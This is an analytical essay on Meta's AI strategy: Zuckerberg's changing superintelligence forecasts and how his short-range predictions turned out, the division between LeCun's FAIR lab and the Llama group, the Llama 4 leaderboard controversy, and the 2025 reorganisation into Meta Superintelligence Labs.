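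Zuckerberg was just as imprecise about terms. He told Patel that all the leading laboratories were trying to build "general intelligence, superintelligence, whatever you call it". The same week he gave an interview to Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business. In *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he described "this AGI future" as the continuation of a hundred-year trend in which people work less and spend more time on entertainment and culture, but he gave no year for it.

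### "Coming into sight" and "now in sight"

Zuckerberg's language changed in the summer of 2025. On 30 June he sent staff the memo that created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that took in all of Meta's AI teams. He opened the memo, which Fortune published in full, by writing that, with AI progress speeding up, "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". He didn't define superintelligence, but Fortune defined it for readers as AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks.

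Zuckerberg also used the memo to introduce eleven researchers, nearly all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a line on what each had built, and promised more hires in the coming weeks. The memo's only deadline was for Meta's own models. Zuckerberg wanted the next generation "to get to the frontier in the next year or so", meaning the level of the best models in the world at the time.

A month later, on 30 July, he changed the phrase to "now in sight" in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He again did not define superintelligence, but he described a *personal superintelligence* that would know its user deeply and help them reach their goals, create things, have adventures and be a better friend.

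Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that "the rest of this decade seems likely to be the decisive period" for determining whether superintelligence becomes a tool for individuals or a force for replacing much of society. This implies he thought superintelligence was fairly close, since nobody would call the next five years decisive for a technology fifty years away. But it isn't a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by about 2030, because companies and governments could settle who controls it well before anyone builds it.

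Zuckerberg spoke to investors the same day. According to the transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he began with nearly the same words as in the letter but made two additions. He defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", a far more demanding standard than being a helpful assistant. He also added "we think" to the letter's claim that developing it "is now in sight".

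The few-years remark came in reply to Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs, who had asked what Zuckerberg had learned in recent months to justify so much hiring and computing power. Zuckerberg said that the most aggressive assumptions about AI had been the most accurate at each step so far, including in 2025. He thought there was a very high chance that the world would look quite different in a few years. Meta therefore told its staff to "take Superintelligence seriously", because it would soon shape all the company's systems, over a few years rather than a quarter or two.

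Axios, in *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025), summed this up as superintelligence coming "sooner rather than later", though probably in years rather than quarters. That is a fair reading, but firmer than what Zuckerberg said. He was talking about the effect on Meta's systems, and at the start of the same answer he had referred to "really strong AI or Superintelligence or whatever you want to call it". He also called it a bet, based on signals that Meta was "just trying to read". A little later, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked how Meta would lead in superintelligence "over the next ten years". Zuckerberg replied with his research priorities and neither accepted nor corrected the ten-year timeframe.

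Between April and July, he went from "I don't know, maybe" to "in sight". He may have changed his mind, as his remark about aggressive assumptions suggests. But he was also recruiting during those months, after Llama 4 fell short of expectations, and a researcher choosing between Meta and OpenAI would want to hear that superintelligence was near. His statements don't show whether a change of mind or the need to recruit mattered more.

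### The "glimpses" of self-improvement

As his only evidence in the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that over the last few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". For anyone who believes in recursive self-improvement, this was the most important claim in the letter, because it suggested that the process had started.

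Zuckerberg partly explained this on the call. He said teams inside Meta had adapted Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that could help raise quality and engagement by improving the Facebook algorithm, which chooses the posts people see. He called this "a fairly profound thing" but said it was happening in low volume and probably hadn't contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

In this example, Llama suggests or makes a change that improves the software that ranks posts, but Llama itself stays the same. For the loop that Patel described, Llama's work would have to produce a better Llama, which would then do better work on the next version. The phrase "our AI systems improving themselves" is defensible if it covers everything Meta runs, since the ranking software is also AI, but most readers would have understood it as a model making itself smarter.

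In the June memo, Zuckerberg had written of "an increasing number of agents across Meta that help improve our products and technology". This is very likely the same work, and the description closely matches his explanation on the call. In the letter a month later, he described it as self-improvement and a reason to think superintelligence was in sight.

Meta had also published research on models that help to train themselves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a version of Llama 2 wrote several answers to each question, graded them, and trained on its own grades. Both the answers and the grading improved over successive rounds. This is closer to what the letter described, although researchers had designed the procedure. It can't be the new development Zuckerberg had seen in "the last few months", because it was published a year and a half before he wrote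 the letter.

Zuckerberg's claim is hard to judge because he gave no measure of the improvement, and did not say how much of the work people still did or whether any of the gains had gone into training the next model. On the call, he declined to go into detail about the research. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, came closest to giving a measure. She said that Meta was using Llama to act on bug reports, and that top-line reports about Facebook's feed and notifications in the United States and Canada had fallen by roughly 30 per cent over ten months. Acting on bug reports is useful maintenance work, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is near.

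Zuckerberg spoke of self-improvement as something still to come. On the same July call, he said that anyone building something smarter than people would have to find a way for it to improve itself. On the April 2026 call, he said that models could still learn from people today, but that "at some point, the models will have to improve themselves", as quoted in Constellation Research's *How Meta is thinking about AI models, ROI, CapEx*. He would hardly have said this if Meta's models had been improving themselves in any strong sense since mid-2025.

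The agents did exist, and Meta kept using them. In July 2026 Li said that they were evaluating the quality of posts, spotting trends and testing changes to the ranking. She also said that the number of launches they produced had grown in the first half of the year, but gave no figure.

### Other people's dates

On the next earnings call, on 29 October 2025, Zuckerberg no longer offered even a loose forecast of his own. He said there was "a range of timelines", according to Meta's transcript, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), with some people expecting superintelligence in a few years and others in "5, 7 years, or longer". He used that range to argue, as he had on a podcast in September, that Meta should build early and be ready for the most optimistic cases.

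Zuckerberg's range includes the estimates of nearly everyone in the field. Counting from October 2025, a few years means about 2028, seven years means 2032, and "or longer" sets no upper limit. The range also includes LeCun's estimate of a decade, which runs to about 2034.

Analysts gave him two chances to be more exact. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether investors should expect a frontier model in 2026, and Zuckerberg answered that Meta had no specific timing to announce. Ross Sandler of Barclays said rival laboratories had goals such as achieving AGI, which he called "a little esoteric", and asked how Meta's new team balanced these against products that make money. Zuckerberg replied that better reasoning would help assistants, business software and advertising, and that better video would give people creative tools. He expected an "exponential curve in new technology capabilities",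 but he didn't mention AGI or say when it would arrive.

Zuckerberg was usually more guarded with investors than with the public. He told Joe Rogan that companies would have an AI engineer, but told investors only that one would become possible. He also told investors that the self-improving agents worked in low volume, a qualification missing from the letter. Earnings calls encourage this caution. Unlike a podcast, each call opens with a warning that actual results may differ materially from the executives' predictions, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

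But Zuckerberg also made his most specific statements to investors. He gave both the "few years" timeline and the strict definition of superintelligence on an earnings call, and neither appears in the memo or the letter. When answering analysts' follow-up questions about money, he sometimes said more about timing than he would have volunteered.

### "On track" and "closer"

In 2026 Zuckerberg mostly stopped saying when superintelligence would arrive and instead reported progress towards personal superintelligence. On 28 January he predicted a "major AI acceleration" during the year, according to *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026). He described the goal as AI that understands a person's history, interests, content and relationships. In the results announcement of 29 April, he said, "We're on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta, 2026), but neither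 he nor the announcement gave a date.

Zuckerberg still gave no date on 29 July 2026. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he used the phrase "as we get closer to personal superintelligence" to introduce a passage about smart glasses. He did not repeat the previous year's definition, AI that surpasses people in every way. He stressed that personal superintelligence would need "a very clear mental model" of what is going on in a person's life and of their goals, which an assistant could have without being smarter than its user.

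Zuckerberg's claims of progress are hard to assess because he used one name for two goals and switched between them without saying so.

He did make one long-range forecast on that call. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that in five years billions of people would not have a personal agent, a program that understands their goals and works on them around the clock. That would be mid-2031, though he immediately added "or whatever period of time you want". The forecast is about how many people will use a product, and it could come true with agents not much smarter than today's. He acknowledged that Meta had not yet released such an agent, and that existing ones took a lot of work to set up and tended to break down.

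### How his short-range forecasts turned out

Zuckerberg's forecasts about 2025 and 2026 had deadlines, so it is possible to check them.

| Forecast | When and to whom | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant, probably Meta's, reaches over a billion people | January 2025, investors | End of 2025 | Met by July 2025, counting monthly users |
| Llama and open source become the most advanced models | January 2025, investors | End of 2025 | Missed |
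| AI can do a mid-level engineer's work | January 2025, Rogan and investors | End of 2025 | Roughly met by other companies, not by Meta's own models |
| AI writes most of the code for Llama work | April 2025, Patel | April to October 2026 | Probably met, but Meta gave no figure on its July 2026 call |
| Meta's models reach the frontier | June 2025, staff | Mid to late 2026 | Missed so far |

Zuckerberg's easiest forecast was that Meta AI would reach a billion users. It already had 700 million monthly users in January 2025, because Meta had put it inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. The result shows how well Meta can distribute a product, but it doesn't test his judgement about AI's abilities.

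Zuckerberg's 2025 forecast for Llama was wrong. In January 2025 he said the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead", and that 2025 could well be the year when Llama and open source became the most advanced and most widely used models. By the end of June, Fortune was reporting that Llama 4 had underperformed, that Meta had repeatedly delayed its largest version, and that the company had yet to release a model trained to reason. In July 2026, when an analyst asked whether Meta could simply rely on open models, Zuckerberg said they were not as strong as frontier models.

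Whether the engineer forecast came true depends on what a mid-level engineer does. By the end of 2025, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish many programming tasks that would take a person several hours. That supports the version he gave investors, that it would become possible to build such an agent. But a mid-level engineer also decides what is worth building, talks to colleagues and looks after a system for years, and the agents were much weaker at that. The forecast also included "we at Meta", and the company released no model of that standard in 2025. In January 2026 Zuckerberg said that "a single, very talented person" could now do work that had taken a big team. This is a strong claim about productivity, but not a claim that AI could do the work without a person.

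Zuckerberg told Patel that "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would write most of the code going towards "these efforts", meaning the coding and research agents that Meta was building to advance Llama. The podcast's title, "AI will write most Meta code in 18 months", covers far more software. He excluded autocomplete, where a programmer starts a line and the machine finishes it. He meant a system that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems, and writes better code than the average very good person on the team.

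The eighteen months ended in October 2026. On the July call, neither Zuckerberg nor Li gave a share of code written by AI, for model work or for anything else. But Li gave an indirect sign when she named payments for other companies' AI among the main reasons Meta's expenses had grown 55 per cent in a year, alongside pay, infrastructure and legal costs. She didn't say what the AI was for, but programming is the most likely use, since Zuckerberg said on the same call that coding was the first real market for agents. He had told Patel that Meta's teams were free to use Anthropic's Claude where it was the better tool. So AI probably writes most of the code for Meta's models by now, with competitors' systems doing much of the work. Writing better code than a very good engineer on the team is a harder test, and Meta has given outsiders no way to judge whether AI meets it.

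The forecast about the frontier mattered most to the new division. MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after the memo. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI push. By July the company had version 1.1. Sandler said on that month's call that it was close to the best available for its price, but at the cheaper and less intelligent end of the market.

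Zuckerberg did not dispute this. He explained that Muse Spark came from an early step on a "scaling ladder", in which a laboratory trains small models first, studies the new behaviour that appears at each size, and then builds larger ones. He thought the model was very impressive for its size and for such a young laboratory. This is a reasonable defence, but in making it he also admitted that Meta was not at the frontier thirteen months after the memo. As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

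Zuckerberg's wrong forecasts were about Meta's position relative to its competitors. He was more accurate about how fast the whole industry would move, and more accurate on that than the sceptics of AI coding. His statement that superintelligence was "in sight" was a forecast about the industry, since he never wrote that Meta would reach it first.

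## How could Meta hold both positions at once until 2025?

LeCun's doubts about language models did not slow Meta's work on them, because other people were doing it. FAIR did open, long-term research, while the GenAI organisation built Llama and put it into Meta's apps. Until mid-2025 Zuckerberg also gave no hint of when general intelligence might arrive, so nobody at Meta had to decide whether LeCun's slower approach would produce it in time.

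### Who did the work

LeCun described how the work was split in a November 2025 post on X, summarised in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). About a dozen researchers at FAIR's Paris office built the first Llama, and GenAI built versions 2 to 4. LeCun worked on none of them, and had concentrated since 2018 on world models, planning and learning from video.

Other accounts give LeCun or his lab a larger part. Landymore writes in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* that Zuckerberg ordered LeCun to develop a language model after ChatGPT came out. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, credits FAIR with Llama 2 as well as the first Llama. By then LeCun had a motive to distance himself from Llama, since he was about to start a company based on a rival idea. But The Pragmatic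 Engineer, a software industry newsletter, also credits GenAI with Llama 2 and every later version.

| | FAIR | GenAI organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Open research without product deadlines | Llama, and AI features for Meta's apps |
| Built | The first Llama; V-JEPA 2 | Llama 2, 3 and 4 |
| Head | Joelle Pineau, 2023 to 2025 | Ahmad Al-Dahle, from 2023 |
| Under Cox from | January 2024 | February 2023 |
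| LeCun's part | Research direction | Some recruiting; the case for open release |

LeCun defended this division while he was at Meta. In April 2025 he told Goldman that having a product group let FAIR refocus on long-term research. He had a point, because Meta had to respond to ChatGPT, and without GenAI that job would probably have stayed with FAIR. He also did not want to run the product side himself. "I kind of hated being a director," he said of his years in charge of FAIR, according to 1001rss' *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager*.

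### Freedom as a way to hire scientists

Facebook had to make concessions to hire LeCun. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science shortly after his appointment, he recalled that the company first asked him and Yoshua Bengio for advice on deep learning, then asked whether he wanted a job. He said he would not leave New York University or New York, and recommended other people. After he talked to Zuckerberg by phone and then in California, Facebook agreed to both conditions and opened a lab in the city, up the street from his university office.

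He then offered similar terms to others. When FAIR was hiring professors part-time in Seattle and Pittsburgh, he told GeekWire that the company let academics keep their own meaningful research and was "not too possessive about IP". William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, told Goldman that people there could do what a professor does, with far more computing power and a lot of money. Another former researcher recalled pitching a project to a manager and simply starting on it.

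FAIR had around 1,000 employees by April 2025, so the offer clearly attracted people, but it was less effective at keeping them. The first Llama paper had 14 authors, and more than half of them had left within about six months of its publication in February 2023. At least eight top researchers left in the year before Goldman's article. Several of those who left had learned at FAIR how to build a strong language model, and by 2023 investors would pay them to do it elsewhere. Two of the Llama researchers founded Mistral AI, a French start-up that competes with Meta.

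LeCun's reputation also helped the Llama group. The Information reported that in 2024 Michal Valko, a researcher leaving Google DeepMind for GenAI, publicly thanked Zuckerberg, LeCun and Pineau for their "very personal involvement". LeCun was helping to hire people to build language models even though he thought such models could not reach human-level intelligence, which makes sense if he considered them useful products.

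In 2025 Meta reduced FAIR's freedom to publish by requiring additional review of its work before publication. The Information reported that this bothered LeCun so much that in September he mused to colleagues about stepping down as FAIR's chief scientist.

### Was FAIR an insurance policy?

Some evidence suggests that Meta paid for a second approach in case language models stalled. LeCun said in 2026 that both Zuckerberg and Bosworth had backed the world-model project, according to *LLM-pilled*, French Tech Journal's report from the VivaTech conference. FAIR called the project AMI, for advanced machine intelligence, and Pineau led it until she left. One former researcher told Goldman that companies keep such teams to be ready for "the next wave of innovations".

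Meta probably spent much less on LeCun's research than on generative AI. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the teams working on generative AI, though Meta declined to comment on how it allocated its chips. Model sizes give a rough idea of the difference. The main network in V-JEPA 2, the best result of LeCun's programme, had about a billion adjustable parameters in 2025, while the largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion in 2023. Size is an imperfect guide to spending because video is expensive to process, but Meta would have had to process a great deal of it to close a gap that large.

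LeCun's work on world models was insurance against language models failing as a method, which didn't happen. Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, but rival companies were doing well with language models, so the failure reflected on Meta and was little evidence against the method. Zuckerberg responded by hiring more people who knew how to build language models. He could have done this while still valuing world models as insurance, because they were years from being ready. So the decision doesn't show that he had stopped believing in world models, only that he didn't think they could help Meta soon.

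### The case for open models

LeCun most clearly influenced who could use Llama. Meta had licensed the first version for research only. Its leaders then debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly, and LeCun and Bosworth argued vehemently for it. According to LeCun's account in French Tech Journal, Zuckerberg ended the debate by saying, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

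Landymore writes that LeCun agreed to develop Llama on condition that it be open and free. This overstates LeCun's power. In his own post, LeCun claimed only to have argued for opening Llama 2, and he said at VivaTech that Zuckerberg made the decision after hearing from several people.

Releasing models openly suited Meta's business. Meta made its money from advertising and, unlike OpenAI, did not depend on selling access to a model, so it gave up little by releasing Llama. Outside developers improved the software around Llama, and a free alternative put pressure on competitors' prices. But Meta needed an answer to people who thought that publishing powerful models was dangerous, since nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it.

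LeCun's defence of releasing models openly followed from his technical views. If language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, then giving one away cannot release a superintelligence. He said that they spread knowledge but do not generate it, and compared them to the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist. He said at VivaTech that anyone who blocked them as dangerous would be "a medieval obscurantist". He accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open models practically illegal, and thought it arrogant to believe that only a few people can be trusted to control AI.

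Few people could make this case for Meta as well as LeCun. He had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who by 2023 were the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe, so politicians heard one prizewinner contradict the other two. In September 2023 he appeared before the US Senate's intelligence committee as Meta's chief AI scientist. He seems to have believed what he said, since he was still saying it in 2026, after he had left Meta and the company had kept its leading model closed.

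But a language model doesn't have to match people at everything to help someone break into computers or design a weapon, so doubts about human-level intelligence answer only part of the safety question. LeCun responded to security worries by saying that email also brought spam and scams, and people dealt with those. That is reasonable for nuisances but less so for harms that nobody can undo. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 also counts against LeCun's claim that language models only pass on existing knowledge.

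Zuckerberg needed this argument more than his own statements suggest. In January 2024 he promised to build general intelligence and to "open source it responsibly". Some experts and politicians already feared such systems, and the promise would have been alarming if general intelligence had been a few years away. Because his own chief scientist said it was nowhere near, the promise sounded like a plan for sharing useful software.

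### What LeCun got

LeCun told the Financial Times that Facebook had given him "a tabula rasa with a carte blanche" in the early years. Landymore also quotes him saying that money was "clearly not going to be a problem". He kept his professorship and his students, and he managed few people for most of his time at Meta.

Meta's funding mattered to LeCun because he had to train each version of his design at some scale before anyone could tell whether it worked, and a university could not easily have paid for that.

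LeCun was also free to contradict his employer. On 20 January 2024, two days after Zuckerberg adopted general intelligence as Meta's goal, a video clip circulated in which LeCun called the idea nonsense because even people don't have general intelligence. IBTimes UK included the clip in *Meta's AI Reorg To Build Super Chatbots And Attract Top Minds*, its article about the announcement. LeCun remained chief AI scientist for nearly two more years.

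LeCun had little control over how Meta used its resources. He could not move chips from Llama to world models or make a product team try one of FAIR's ideas. This was only a minor inconvenience while FAIR had enough resources for its own work, but it became a serious weakness when those resources ran short.

### Why neither side needed a date

In a January 2024 post, Zuckerberg called general intelligence Meta's "long term vision", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring*. LeCun disliked the term "general intelligence", but he did not object to a distant goal of building very capable machines and sharing them, and he had been working towards such a goal since 2013.

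In the meantime, Meta wanted products, and a language model does not need to lead to human-level intelligence to answer questions in WhatsApp, translate a post or help a shop reply to its customers. LeCun insists that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, but he has called them superhuman at translation and at some kinds of coding. Zuckerberg could therefore fund Llama for its usefulness alone, and he could use the same chips if language models later turned out to lead there.

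LeCun and Zuckerberg also ultimately wanted similar products. In his 2013 or 2014 interview at New York University, LeCun said that Facebook needed to give each user a "digital best friend" that understood the person's aspirations and interests, though he thought this would take a long time. The personal superintelligence that Zuckerberg described in his 2025 letter is nearly the same idea.

In 2024 Zuckerberg could fund both kinds of research without saying when he expected language models to reach superintelligence. Committing to a date would have made the disagreement matter more for how Meta used its money and chips. If he expected superintelligence in three years, a world-model programme that needed ten would finish seven years too late, and every chip it used would slow Meta down against OpenAI and Google. If he expected language models to take twenty years, or to stall, the same programme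 would be a good investment.

Holding both positions became harder after Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo to staff. His and LeCun's public timelines were no longer far apart by then, but Meta ranked projects by what could work within a year or two, so FAIR's main project lost priority.

### Signs of strain

FAIR's researchers had felt pressure on the arrangement since at least 2023, although LeCun complained about it in public only after he had decided to leave.

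LeCun told the Financial Times that his side had "really cool stuff" the product teams should have adopted, but that they chose what was safe and proven and so fell behind, The Decoder reported. He did not say which ideas he meant, so outsiders can't judge whether they would have helped Llama. Meta, by contrast, told Goldman in April 2025 that FAIR and GenAI worked closely together and that this sped up decisions. When Pineau resigned, the company credited her with breakthroughs that had advanced its products, according to Maginative's *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure*.

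Both statements came months before LeCun's complaint, so neither was a reply to it, and companies usually say such things when a senior person leaves. Some evidence supports Meta, since FAIR's research helped Meta's products tag friends in photos and detect hate speech, but that work was done before GenAI existed. LeCun's account fits better with what several former employees said about the later period, though he was promoting a new company when he gave it.

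**Competition for chips.** In September 2023 The Information reported that many of the original Llama researchers had left after an internal battle over computing resources. They had been competing with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. The first known fight over chips was therefore between two groups building language models, and LeCun's views had no obvious part in it.

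By 2025 the complaint was about GenAI. Former employees told Goldman that Meta had been shifting resources from exploratory research to products since January 2024, when it put FAIR and GenAI under Cox. A former FAIR leader called that change a "blow". Some former employees thought it was natural. Falcon described FAIR's best years as a honeymoon period, and Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer, said it would be great if the lab disappeared, because companies that want fundamental research should give the money to universities. Google had made a similar change by merging its two AI laboratories, so Zuckerberg's dispute with LeCun cannot be the only cause of the pressure on FAIR.

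In June 2025, while Zuckerberg was personally writing to hundreds of researchers, the Wall Street Journal reported that some candidates were wary of joining, partly because LeCun's views on language models seemed to conflict with the strategy they would be hired to carry out. MSPoweruser's *Mark Zuckerberg Leads “Fantastic 50” AI Hiring Spree as Meta Pursues Superintelligence* repeats the point but wrongly says that LeCun would lead the AI division containing the new lab. Candidates could have made the same mistake, and someone who had spent years improving language models at OpenAI would have good reason to refuse a job under LeCun, who called such models a dead end.

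The report relies on unnamed sources, and LeCun was only one of several obstacles to recruiting. The opening of the Journal's article, which appears in OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg Leads AI Recruitment Blitz Armed With $100 Million Pay Packages*, gives more prominence to Meta's troubles with its models and to repeated reorganisations that left candidates unsure who was in charge. A researcher told Fortune (2025) that people did not trust Meta after it laid off about 3,600 employees early that year. Candidates were also comparing Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had better models.

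LeCun's presence did not stop Meta from hiring either, as the eleven new hires named in Zuckerberg's June memo show. But Zuckerberg had apparently begun to look for a different kind of chief scientist. According to Quartz, Meta offered that title to a senior researcher during the same hiring campaign, while LeCun still held it, and the researcher turned it down.

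## How did the 2025 reorganisation decide which view guided the company?

Between April and October 2025, Zuckerberg moved work on Meta's next language models from the people who had built Llama to a new team he had recruited mostly from competitors. He also put FAIR, LeCun's laboratory, under the head of that team. LeCun's side lost staff and standing, but the managers who ran Llama, who had spent two years building the kind of model LeCun doubted, lost more.

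| Date in 2025 | Step | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Joelle Pineau announces that she will leave | Nobody yet | FAIR, which had no named successor |
| 5 April | Meta releases Llama 4 | Nobody | The GenAI organisation, in credibility |
| 27 May | Cox splits the AI product group | Amir Frenkel and Connor Hayes | Ahmad Al-Dahle, who now shared the Llama work; FAIR, one team |
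| 12 June | Meta buys 49% of Scale AI | Alexandr Wang | Nobody at once |
| 30 June | Zuckerberg creates MSL | Wang and Nat Friedman | Cox, who lost the AI teams |
| July | Shengjia Zhao becomes MSL's chief scientist | Zhao | LeCun, in standing |
| August | Wang splits MSL into four groups | TBD Lab | Al-Dahle and Frenkel, whose unit disappeared |
| 22 October | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs | TBD Lab, which kept hiring | FAIR, product and infrastructure teams |

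### A new head for FAIR

Pineau announced on 1 April that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years at Meta. According to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025), she wrote that it was time "to create space for others to pursue the work", and she named no successor. Llama 4 came out four days after her announcement, so she cannot have been reacting to its reception.

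Rob Fergus replaced her in May. He had founded the laboratory with LeCun, a fellow professor at New York University, and then spent five years at Google. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, quotes him saying on LinkedIn that Meta's commitment to long-term research "remains unwavering". New laboratory heads usually say this, so his appointment is better evidence of Meta's plans. A company planning to wind down LeCun's programme would hardly have picked one of the lab's founders to run the lab, so in May Meta probably still meant to keep FAIR and the Llama group going side by side. Cox's reorganisation later that month fits this. He moved one team but otherwise left FAIR where it was, and Axios reported that he cut no jobs.

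### The Llama 4 leaderboard

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April. The Information had reported a day earlier that technical problems had delayed them (Huang and Palazzolo, *Llama 4's Rocky Debut*). In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta said Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their game results.

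Meta had earned the score with what the announcement called "an experimental chat version", but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site allowed customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. But the site gave voters and readers no notice that the result did not apply to the model they could use. When the site ranked the downloadable Maverick, it came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had been out for some time.

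Critics also made a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained the models on test sets, the questions developers use to measure models after training. This would be like letting students study the exam paper beforehand. Al-Dahle, who ran the GenAI organisation, replied that it was "simply not true and we would never do that". According to The Decoder, he said the quality that users saw was uneven because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and the services running them needed several days to set them up properly.

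His denial covered the test sets, but Meta did not deny that it had entered a special version on the leaderboard. Later in April, Zuckerberg told Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He offered this as a reason to distrust benchmarks, although Meta had put the score at the top of its announcement.

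It is less clear how far the practice went. Meta's own announcement is the evidence for the leaderboard, but the evidence for other benchmarks comes from later accounts. Fortune (2026) writes that Meta later admitted using unreleased versions, each tuned for particular tasks, to raise its scores in those areas. The Decoder reported that LeCun, who had not worked on the model, said after deciding to leave that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

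*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site in a single month before the release. The study examined about two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, and concluded that the site had quietly let a few companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions and publish only the best result.

Picking the highest-scoring of the 27 variants inflates the score even if nobody tunes anything. If the variants were equally good and luck in the voting typically shifted each rating by ten points, the highest would look about twenty points better than it really was. Luck of this size cannot explain a fall from the top of the table to 32nd place, so most of that gap must have come from the tuning. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models, though others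 came from universities such as Princeton and Stanford.

### Behemoth

Meta announced a third model, Behemoth, on the same day but did not release it. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, about five times as many as Maverick. Meta's engineers trained the smaller models partly to reproduce its answers, a common way to pass some of a large model's ability to one that is cheap enough to put in an app. Meta said Behemoth, though still in training, already beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its closest rivals from Anthropic and Google on several science and mathematics tests. Zuckerberg told Patel it would be Meta's first model that was "sort of at the frontier".

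Meta had planned internally to release Behemoth in April, then in June, then in the autumn or later, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). Engineers were struggling to improve the model much, and some employees wondered whether it improved enough on earlier models to be worth releasing. Meta had never publicly committed to a date (Nusca, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, 2025). The April announcement had already suggested problems in the later stages of training. To get a good result, the team had discarded 95 per cent of its example answers, compared with about half for the smaller models, and had rebuilt much of its training software. In August, Capital Brief cited a New York Times report that Meta would abandon Behemoth after disappointing tests.

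In May 2025 there were two reasonable explanations for this, with opposite implications for Meta. One was that very large language models had stopped improving much. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a researcher at New York University, told Dow Jones that progress was "quite small across all the labs". OpenAI was late with GPT-5, and Anthropic had not yet released the larger model it had announced the previous year. If this explanation was correct, LeCun had been right about scaling, and Meta should have moved money to other methods.

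The other explanation was that Meta's own team had done the job badly. According to Dow Jones, senior executives blamed the people who had built Llama 4 for the lack of progress on Behemoth and were considering significant management changes. This mattered more for LeCun than anything that happened to FAIR that spring. Had the executives blamed the method instead, Zuckerberg would have had a reason to turn to world models rather than hire a better team.

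The executives' diagnosis looks largely right in hindsight. OpenAI and Anthropic got past their delays, and language models improved quickly over the following eighteen months, partly because developers trained them to reason at length. Meta had not yet released a model trained this way.

### $14.3 billion for Scale AI

On 12 June Meta announced that it was paying $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, the data-labelling company that Wang ran. The price valued Scale at just over $29 billion, and the shares carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale remained independent under an interim chief executive, Jason Droege. Wang kept a seat on its board and took a small group of its employees with him to Meta, which said he would "work on our superintelligence efforts", as RTÉ's *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion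 dollar stake* reported.

Meta already bought data from Scale, so it was paying mainly for Wang and for a closer relationship with the supplier. O'Brien lists similar deals in which Microsoft hired the head of Inflection AI, Google hired the leaders of Character.AI, and Amazon hired the leaders of Adept. None of the three bought the start-up outright, and they spent far less than Meta.

Scale's main product is also closely tied to LeCun's criticism of language models. The company hires people to write and grade training examples, and LeCun said such examples could never cover every question. Zuckerberg's deal with Scale was the largest AI purchase in Meta's history.

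Reporters asked LeCun about the deal at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 11 June, the day before the announcement. He dodged the question, but said that his research team's plan had "always been to reach human intelligence and go beyond it", and that the team now had a clearer idea of how. Going beyond human intelligence is superintelligence by most definitions, so he and Wang had the same goal but disagreed about how to reach it.

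### Meta Superintelligence Labs

In a memo on 30 June, Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence was coming into sight and created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). The division took in every AI team at Meta: the Llama group, the product teams and FAIR. He added a new laboratory, which became TBD Lab, to build the next generation of models. Wang led the division, and Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub, joined him to head products and applied research. Cox lost the teams he had rearranged five weeks earlier.

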